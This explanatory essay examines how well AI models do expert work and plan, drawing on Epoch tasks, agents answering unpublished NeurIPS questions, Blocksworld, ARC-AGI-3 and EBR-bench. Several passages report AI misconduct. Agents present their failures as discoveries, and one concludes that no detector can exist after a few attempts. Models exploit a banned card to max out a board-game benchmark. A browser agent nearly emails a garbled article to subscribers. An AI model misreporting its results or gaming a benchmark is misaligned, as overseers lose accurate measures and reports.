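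There is no human score to compare with the 65%. Employees normally get comments from colleagues before they publish anything, so a new employee's first draft might not score 100% either. In the one direct comparison Hong and colleagues give, Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart crammed with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean and simple one. Epoch's staff also had a personal stake, since they were judging whether AI could replace them.

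Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the organisation now partly automates that work. Including the task would have raised Fable 5.1's average only from 65% to about 68%, assuming all tasks counted equally and it scored 100% on this one. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, future scores will increasingly understate how much of its work AI can do.

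Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had made a smaller and less formal attempt in February. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, trying to get an AI to complete it.

| Task | AI used | Main problem | When Ho gave AI a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs an economic model | Claude Code | Wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
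| Write an article about supplied data | Claude Opus 4.5 | So many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Claude's browser extension, then ChatGPT Atlas | Slow copying, then missing and invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The tasks Ho found easiest were not the easiest for AI. He found writing an article easier than rebuilding the website, but expected AI to take longer to master article writing. The third task was mostly tedious copying and pasting. At one point, ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

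Ho counted a task as a success only if he would actually use the result, so his three failures can't be compared directly with October's 65%. Most of the October outputs would also have failed by his rule. The charts are better evidence of progress. In February, Opus 4.5 left charts out of its first draft, and it still had trouble placing text in them after Ho had given it about 40 comments. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart that Epoch would accept without comments.

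Newer models have not changed the overall conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Research questions without a published answer

Research is harder to grade than a chart because nobody has a complete list of what a good result should contain. Researchers sometimes submit AI-written papers to conferences to see whether reviewers accept them, but acceptance decisions are inconsistent. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

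Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were still unpublished, so it couldn't have seen the answers in its training data or found them online. The researchers who wrote the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

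One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model itself, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access.

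The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this part of the work had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

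Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on detecting unfamiliar data scored 1. The reviewers thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the ones the reviewers had first tried themselves. The agents went wrong after disappointing early results. The agent working on personas had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but it settled on the first after five hours. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

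The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Astra made a similar mistake in the Epoch experiment, presenting its own failure as a discovery about the world.

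The agents had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't rethink the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

In the test on Erdős's conjectures, a computer could check whether a proof was complete. Here the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

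The reviewers may have been harsher than strangers, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the researchers who designed the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But both papers had faults that didn't depend on anyone's taste, such as exceeding the page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

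The comparison with people is also uneven, because the original authors had months and far more computing power. A good researcher with only six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, which had not used all the resources they already had. The instructions may have contributed to the weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and had no way to report failure.

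To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about unfamiliar data to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and contributed nothing new. Two questions are too few to represent AI research, and both models are older than Astra. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

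Epoch AI's InnovationEval reached a similar result without relying on reviewers' opinions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique that would improve performance as much as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This first version of the test used only one human technique for comparison, so it can't show how models would do on other research problems.

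## Does responding only to prompts rule out planning?

The agent in the NeurIPS test that dropped its own research schedule after a few hours seems to have planned badly. Some critics of language models would say that it wasn't planning at all, because a language model does nothing until something prompts it. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A language model acts only when something prompts it.
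2. Whatever acts only when prompted does not look ahead.
3. Therefore, a language model does not plan.
4. Experts plan.
5. Therefore, a language model is not an expert.

Critics usually point to one fact about language models and leave the rest of the argument unstated. The fact may be that a model acts only when prompted, that it produces text one token at a time, or that it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each objection needs its own answer.

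### Planning, reactivity and initiative

Planning means representing a future state, or a sequence of steps, and letting it guide what one does now. A driver plans when she fills the tank tonight because tomorrow's road has no petrol station. Reactivity means acting only in response to an input. Initiative means starting an action, or raising a problem, that nobody asked for. A reactive system can still plan, because planning concerns how it arrives at an action rather than what prompts it to act.

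In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman called people "planning creatures" because we often decide in advance what we will do. Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of larger plans, which are usually incomplete and feed into later reasoning. According to Lund University's summary of his lectures, *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), a partial plan settles a question about the future, raises the problem of how to carry it out, and filters the possible solutions.

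Suppose a manager asks an employee to run a conference in May. Once the employee decides to do it, she needs to find a venue and can no longer take a holiday that month. Both would be true if the conference had been her own idea. So on Bratman's account, she has a plan even though someone else asked for it.

### A chess program, a consultant and a timer

A chess program does nothing until someone enters a position, and then it looks ahead. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and prominent critic of language models, describes the method in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024). The program explores the tree of moves that it and its opponent could make, and picks the move most likely to lead to victory. If every position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation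 with James Manyika, LeCun explains that modern programs use a neural network to score the possible moves and explore only the best ones. Keeping three moves at each position would leave 81 lines.

A chess program that acts only when somebody enters a position may still decline to take a pawn because doing so would lose its queen two moves later. It has planned, since it represented a future position and used it to choose its present move, and step 2 of the argument is therefore false.

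Many chess programs play their opening moves from a stored list and search ahead only when the list runs out. Such a program waits for its opponent before each move, but it plans only some of its moves. We therefore can't tell whether a program looked ahead just from knowing that it was prompted.

Chess has fixed rules and a definite goal, so it is simpler than professional work, and a chess program's planning may be a poor model of an expert's. But this gives no reason to think that the program would plan better if it chose for itself when to play.

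People can be reactive at work too. A consultant might never look for business and do only what her clients request. A hospital asks her to find out why patients wait so long. She spends six weeks on the job, deciding whom to interview, which records to request and in what order. She plans throughout, although she wouldn't have started without the hospital's request.

A program can run without a person's prompt and still do no planning. For example, a timer can start a program every night at two o'clock that copies a firm's files. Nobody prompts the program, and it doesn't look ahead. The firm could also use the timer to start a language model each morning with an instruction to check the firm's contracts for approaching deadlines. The model would receive the same text as if an employee had typed it, so it would plan exactly as well or as badly. If needing a person's prompt ruled out planning,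 adding a timer would remove that obstacle without changing how well the model plans.

In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a robot called Herbert that wandered around offices collecting drink cans. Herbert acted without waiting for requests and without planning. It had no central program that decided to fetch a can and worked out the steps. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something came between the fingers. Brooks took robots like this as evidence that a good deal of intelligent behaviour needs no planning with an internal model of the world.

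Herbert also helps explain why step 2 can sound plausible. Roboticists call a robot reactive when its current sensor readings lead directly to its next movement, without any prediction of what will follow. By definition, such a robot doesn't plan. A language model that needs a prompt is reactive in a different sense, because something outside it has to start it. Anyone who uses "reactive" for both may think they have shown that the model can't plan when they have shown only that it needs a prompt.

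Initiative doesn't require planning either. A nurse who shouts for help when a visitor collapses is acting without being asked, and perhaps without having planned what to do next.

| Case | Needs a request each time | Looks ahead | Does something nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program searching for a move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consultant who keeps to her brief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nightly backup on a timer | No | No | No |
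| Herbert, the can-collecting robot | No | No | No |
| Nurse who shouts for help | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

### The model starts nothing itself

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten put the popular form of this objection as "impetus is the differentiator between humans and agents". Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make a much more careful case in *Transforming Agency*. They hold that a true agent must produce or sustain itself as a distinct individual, have standards of success that arise from its own existence, and be the source of its actions. They call the last condition interactional asymmetry. When a nurse looks after a patient, the result may be just what the patient needs, but the nurse, not the patient, is the source of the action.

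According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT has a "fundamentally reactive nature". In their account, a prompt starts it, and it then follows a fixed path, with some randomness, to the next output. They accept that a language model can "partially escape" this when engineers build it into an agent, because the text it writes changes what it does next.

Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion is about autonomous agency, which is different from planning. Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It meets all three of their conditions because it maintains itself, sugar is good for it, and it regulates its own movement. It need not plan its route. If agency doesn't require planning, a system may also be able to plan without being an agent in this demanding sense. Barandiaran and Almendros also doubt that language models can make complex plans, but they base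 that on separate evidence, including poor results on planning tests.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, similarly conclude that agents built from language models lack "pure agential autonomy" because their behaviour is "ultimately grounded in a human-written prompt". But the paper also describes systems that set and store goals and break them into smaller ones. One is Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. It proposed its own increasingly difficult tasks, wrote code to carry them out, and saved the code that worked. In another experiment, 25 simulated characters in a small town organised a Valentine's Day party after receiving only their initial prompts.

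Step 1 of the argument therefore depends on what "only when prompted" means. If it means that every action needs a new request from a person, step 1 is false for agents, whose later inputs are mostly the results of their own actions. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, worked for eight days on a request to build an operating system. If the phrase means only that something outside the system must have started it, step 1 is true of agents but no longer clearly distinguishes them from people.

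*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that any system that moves on its own needs a driving force, which it describes as a goal set by the system's designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". People didn't choose to need food or company, but they plan how to get both. One of the paper's examples is Coscientist, a system based on a language model. Most of the decisions came after the prompt, which told Coscientist to perform a particular chemical reaction with the available reagents. Coscientist searched the web for suitable conditions and then carried out the reaction in a real laboratory.

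Good planning matters more when an agent works without further prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that in a chat, a person can ignore a wrong answer or steer the conversation back on course. An agent working alone may build on its own mistakes, so even a low error rate at each step can spoil a long job. This risk is a reason to test how well agents plan and check their work, but it doesn't show that they can't plan.

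### One token at a time

LeCun's objection is about how language models produce text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun contrasted this with a bilingual speaker who is explaining a mathematical idea and knows what to say before choosing French or English. Language models, he said, "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". He compared them to a distracted person who answers an easy question automatically.

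Earlier studies found evidence that models planned poorly. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2023, linked some of its failures to the way it wrote word by word. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), a paper on an alternative way of generating text, cites their work among several studies that found next-token predictors poorly suited to planning tasks. Those studies tested models that are now more than two years old, so newer models need to be tested separately.

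The order in which a system produces words doesn't show how it chose them. People speak one word at a time even when they know how the sentence will end. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse the task that shaped a model with the processes inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. Similarly, training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the model may develop various internal methods for doing it well. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an interview in which a physics professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the professor's words well, a model would need to know some physics.

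Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the "Re-description Fallacy". Describing a model as a next-token predictor or a series of matrix multiplications may be accurate, but it doesn't explain which internal processes produce a particular answer. The same objection applies to the assumption that models must plan. Prediction might lead a model to represent what it will write later, but the model might also predict without doing so. Experiments, including some on how models choose rhymes, have looked for such representations directly.

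LeCun has another reason for doubt, which concerns the amount of computation. In his interview with Shaastra, he said that a language model turns an input into an output in a fixed number of steps, whereas a hard problem needs more steps than an easy one. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him making the same point about each word. This is broadly right for a single token, but a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. If each token takes an amount of computation C, then n tokens take about

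n × C

A model that writes 2,000 tokens of working before a one-token answer does about 2,000 times as much computation as one that answers at once. *Beyond Autoregression* accepts that, in theory, enough intermediate steps expand what these models can do. Barandiaran and Almendros note that developers now often build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer.

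By 2026, LeCun was putting more weight on prediction. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which he thinks may make them dangerous. He wants systems with a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action:

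next state = f(current state, action)

A planner can apply this function repeatedly to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, and then search for a sequence that reaches its goal. In the slides for the lecture, LeCun (2026) says that agents based on language models go straight from a state to an action, with no way to predict the action's effects. That would make them reactive in the way Herbert was.

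But LeCun's preferred planner would also wait for instructions. The diagram in his slides includes a task objective and a representation of the initial state, and the system searches for actions that achieve the objective. He faults language models for lacking a world model and a search procedure, but a system could have both and still do nothing until somebody gave it a task.

He has also qualified the claim. In the conversation with Manyika, he said, "There's no search in a pure LLM", but added that some systems generate many candidate sequences and use a separate network to pick the best. He considers these "no longer pure LLMs". So whether language models can plan in his sense depends partly on whether we mean the model alone or the whole system people use. Someone using an AI agent to do a job would care about the whole system.

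Whether bare models lack a world model is also disputed. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models trained on written instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Researchers replaced part of a model's internal representation so that two beakers should count as empty, a situation that neither of the original texts described. The model then wrote instructions that were more often, though not always, consistent with two empty beakers. The setting was also very simple. The result is tentative evidence that a model can keep track of a situation, but it is far from showing that a model can predict the effects of its actions in an office. LeCun has a stake in the dispute, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

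### Nothing lasts between conversations

Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a trained model keeps no record of what it processes except the text so far, which the system feeds back into it. They compare it to Leonard, the main character in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. LeCun made a similar complaint on the podcast, but he listed persistent memory and planning as separate requirements. He was right to do so, because a chess program can look ahead in a game without keeping any record of earlier ones.

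A plan has to last only until the job is done. In a short task, the conversation can hold the plan, because everything the model has written remains available to it. Bratman, as quoted in Metapsychology's review of his later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, thinks the main purpose of plans is to coordinate and organise what people do, including over time. A job that takes several weeks is therefore harder, because an agent that lost its plan every evening could hardly use it to coordinate the work.

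Engineers therefore give agents files or databases in which to store plans and memories. Suppose an agent writes on Monday that it will use one supplier's figures throughout a report, and on Tuesday it reads the note and rejects a table that uses another supplier's. The note settled which figures to use and ruled out an alternative, as Bratman says a plan should. A philosopher might still deny that the agent has an intention, perhaps because it has no commitment to the report, but the note functions as a plan in practice.

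An agent that relies on notes is limited by them, and notes can fail. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mention that the characters in the simulated town sometimes retrieved the wrong memory, or only part of one, and made up events. Those characters ran on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer agents may be better at this.

Learning matters more for expertise. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think an agent's actions and goals must depend on what it has learned as an individual. A capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack open food with a stone may then try the stone on other things. Language-model agents can save some of what they learn, as Voyager did with its code. But a tax adviser who has worked with a family for ten years knows a lot about them that she has never written down. A model that starts each conversation with only a short file on the family may plan well and still give worse advice than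 she does.

### Do experts plan?

Step 4 of the argument, that experts plan, is open to question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts often don't deliberate. He and his brother Stuart described how beginners follow rules, while experts, after long experience, mostly see what a situation calls for and do it. An experienced driver, for example, doesn't calculate when to brake. The brothers once asked the chess master Julio Kaplan to add numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, although the sums should have left him little attention for analysing the game.

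If Dreyfus was right, a lack of deliberation doesn't prove incompetence. LeCun's distracted person, who answers without stopping to think, looks a little like Dreyfus's expert. Dreyfus would have rejected the comparison, because he thought human skill depended on having a body and being involved in the world, and he argued against AI on those grounds.

The main objection to Dreyfus is that experts think hard when a case is unfamiliar or a mistake would have serious consequences. The philosopher Barbara Montero has made a similar argument. Five-second chess is a special case, since strong players in slow tournament games often spend many minutes on one move. Dreyfus accepted that experts with enough time would reflect on an important decision, but he thought they would mostly examine their intuitions rather than calculate from rules.

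Planning can also happen without deliberate thought. The driver may brake because her brain has represented where the car will be in two seconds, even if she never consciously thinks about it. A model could likewise plan in its internal activations without writing anything down.

Step 4 is reasonable for this kind of work. The lawyer whose client says that a deal "feels wrong" may recognise a missing clause at a glance, but she can't run the whole case by instinct. If language models couldn't plan, that would be strong evidence that they can't fill her role. The argument from prompting fails because it doesn't show that they can't plan.

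### Work that nobody asked for

A better argument would be about initiative rather than planning. Some professional roles require people to raise problems that nobody has mentioned, and a model that does only what it is asked will fall short in those roles, however well it plans. GPT-6 Astra failed in this way when its answer about the condo sale left out the later tax deadline.

How much this matters depends on the job. A translator can do excellent work by translating whatever arrives, but a family doctor who answers only the question a patient asks will sometimes miss a serious illness. The consultant with the hospital brief is between the two. Her client may be content with a report on waiting times, but if she notices a ward storing medicines at the wrong temperature, she should say so.

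The need for a prompt didn't cause Astra's failure, since Claude Opus received the same question and mentioned the deadline every time. That need matters more between tasks. A tax adviser who reads about a change in the law may phone a client she hasn't heard from since spring. A model in an ordinary chat window can't do this because it runs only when someone sends it a message. A firm could largely solve this by scheduling an agent to search the clients' files every week for anything the clients should know.

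An agent told to look for problems can still arguably show initiative, since firms give their staff the same kind of broad instruction and we credit the adviser who spots the problem. The hard part is judging what is worth raising. If 4 of 200 clients have a real problem, an agent that sends 40 warnings and catches all 4 will have bothered 36 people unnecessarily, while one that sends only three warnings, all correct, will have missed a client in trouble. Evaluators could measure both kinds of error, as long as the prompts don't reveal where the problems are.

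An employer may also want to limit an AI system's initiative. Barandiaran and Almendros require a true agent to have standards that arise from its own existence, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require it to develop new goals of its own. A tax firm needs much less than that, and might be worried by a system that met these requirements.

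## Planning in puzzles, games and long tasks

A model that responds only when prompted could still plan, but that doesn't show that any model does. One way to test for planning is to set tasks that are hard to complete without working out later steps before choosing earlier ones. Success is evidence of planning unless the model has memorised the answer or can follow a procedure that requires no looking ahead.

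### Stacking blocks

AI researchers have used a puzzle called Blocksworld since the 1970s. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and the solver has to turn one arrangement into another. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reproduces the plain-English rules from PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Under these rules, the solver can pick up a block from the table, take one off another block, put a block down, or stack it on another, but can lift only one block at a time.

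Suppose block C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. A solver who first moves C aside and puts A on B has to take A off again to get B onto C. A solver who first puts B on C buries A under both blocks. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The first move achieves neither half of the goal and is useful only because of the moves that follow.

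Early language models were bad at such puzzles. *PlanBench* (2022, later updated with results for GPT-4) reports that even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests and calls language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

PlanBench also renames the actions. In one version, picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking it becomes "overcome". The prompt still explains when each action is allowed and what it changes, so the puzzle is the same for a program that works from the rules. But a model that has only learned which words usually follow each other in Blocksworld solutions can't use what it learned. A much lower score on the renamed puzzles therefore suggests that the model was relying on familiar patterns. A small drop is harder to interpret, because people would probably also make more mistakes if picking up a block were called "attack".

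Subbarao Kambhampati, the Arizona State University computer scientist who leads the group, concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but can suggest plans for other programs to check. Results at the time supported him. In 2024, his group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the standard Blocksworld puzzles but only about half of the renamed ones.

### Language models against planning programs

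*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares newer models with classical planners, programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, deliveries by truck, elevator control and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The new Blocksworld puzzles have up to 477 blocks, and some solutions take more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's have at most five blocks and take at most 16 steps to solve.

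Each model received the rules and the task in a formal language, two worked examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes. The models couldn't use tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and a separate program checked every plan the models produced. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which doesn't affect a planner.

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
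|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, from their structure even with random names, so it may have benefited from similar puzzles in its training data. But it never recognised the other four. In those it solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary ones, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain much of its success with random names there.

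Some of the tasks can be solved with a fixed procedure. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This always works, and the test accepted any valid plan, however long. A high Blocksworld score is therefore better evidence that a model can track hundreds of moves than that it compares possible sequences of moves. Sokoban is a stricter test because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini's overall lead came largely from domains with repetitive actions, so a different mix of tasks could have put Scorpion Maidu ahead.

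Language models can now produce long, correct plans, so Kambhampati's claim is no longer true if it means that they can't. But they still can't guarantee that a plan is correct. A classical planner returns only plans that follow the rules, while a language model may return one that doesn't work, so someone has to check it. Classical planners are also still much better at finding the shortest plan, and they often need only seconds on a single processor core, whereas the language models run on large clusters of chips.

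Researchers at Apple had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). The accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, passed a certain size. Critics replied that the test had caused some of the failures. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, more than the models had room to write out, and some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. These problems explain only part of the collapse, because some models failed at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. But GPT-5 later produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of Corrêa and colleagues' elevator tasks, so language models have no fixed limit of a few hundred moves.

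### Games without instructions

Unlike these puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't come with stated rules or a stated goal. It is a collection of small turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then work out a route to the goal and change it as new information appears. This makes ARC-AGI-3 closer to open-ended work than most benchmarks, although each game has a definite goal.

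ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game. This doesn't mean that each participant solved them all. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

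When an interactive reasoning benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in one harness and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The model writes its own notes and carries only those forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

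| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is too strong. The article points out that Astra did better with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. But nothing ARC Prize reports suggests that the adapter contains the rules of any game or a program for solving them. It preserves what the model has already worked out, and the model still has to discover the goal and choose the moves. The comparison is a little like testing someone who can remember earlier turns only through a notebook, and then testing the same person with an ordinary memory.

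The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra, together with OpenAI's memory software, can discover goals and plan in these games. It doesn't show that Astra would do as well in software that discards its reasoning. The 62.7% is better for comparing models because it comes from the standard harness, which can test all of them under the same conditions. As TNW notes, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

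Some of the earlier failures occurred because the test setup didn't bring out the models' full ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled the company's scores. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness.

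Astra's notes are more direct evidence of planning than its scores. One entry reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered list of changes to parts of a mechanism. In a third harness, which let Astra write and run code, it wrote one program to find routes through the maze with patrols, another to model the patrols' movements, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Yann LeCun objects that agents based on language models can't predict the effects of their actions. Here a language model built and used a predictor, although the predictor ran as ordinary code outside the model and covered only one small game.

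With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The human participants earned a bonus for completing a game but not for using few actions, so they may have had little reason to limit them. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This makes them much easier to plan for than a client who changes her mind halfway through a project. ARC Prize doesn't consider the score proof of artificial general intelligence.

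### Learning a game by playing it

A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns each game's rules while playing it. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve at a longer game by playing it repeatedly. The game is Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the section that Epoch uses. Models get the rulebook but must discover the 21 scored objectives themselves. They normally play ten times and can take notes throughout. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts.

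Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that frontier models did not improve at the game, even over 30 playthroughs. Much of the models' difficulty was tactical. Obstacles and hostile animals cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 3.5 for random play, and got fewer than eight rounds a day.

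The models also made poor use of their practice runs. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. A sensible player would accept lower scores early on to find out which decks work, which is itself a kind of planning. The models mostly stuck to a few types of deck, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the scored ones sooner. The agents that wrote papers on unpublished NeurIPS questions similarly stopped exploring with most of their time left.

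Newer models do better. By autumn, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that frontier models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best human player. Part of that improvement came from exploiting a single card. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the researcher's reports, says that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts this way. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it because it let players avoid most of the fatigue and travel problems that the benchmark was meant to test.

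A high score may reflect what a model could do from the start, so Epoch measures learning separately. It compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result after two in a fresh run. In July, the differences were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. So current models can learn something from experience by keeping notes, which the July models apparently couldn't do.

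For its small human comparison group, Epoch recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. Participants' experience with the game varied, so a model that scores above the group's median doesn't necessarily play like an expert.

An audit that Epoch commissioned from Generality Labs also found that the setup "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". The models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditors suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model manages on its own, but an employer could simply remind the model to reorganise its notes.

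### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures time horizons across many tasks, mostly in software. It records how long each task takes skilled people, has a model attempt it, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. A 50% horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, not that it works for five hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

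A time horizon is only weak evidence of planning. Many long tasks require doing things in a sensible order and remembering earlier decisions, but a task can also be long because it consists of many similar small jobs. METR's tasks are clearly specified and mostly easy to score automatically, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model can work out what to do when the goal is unclear.

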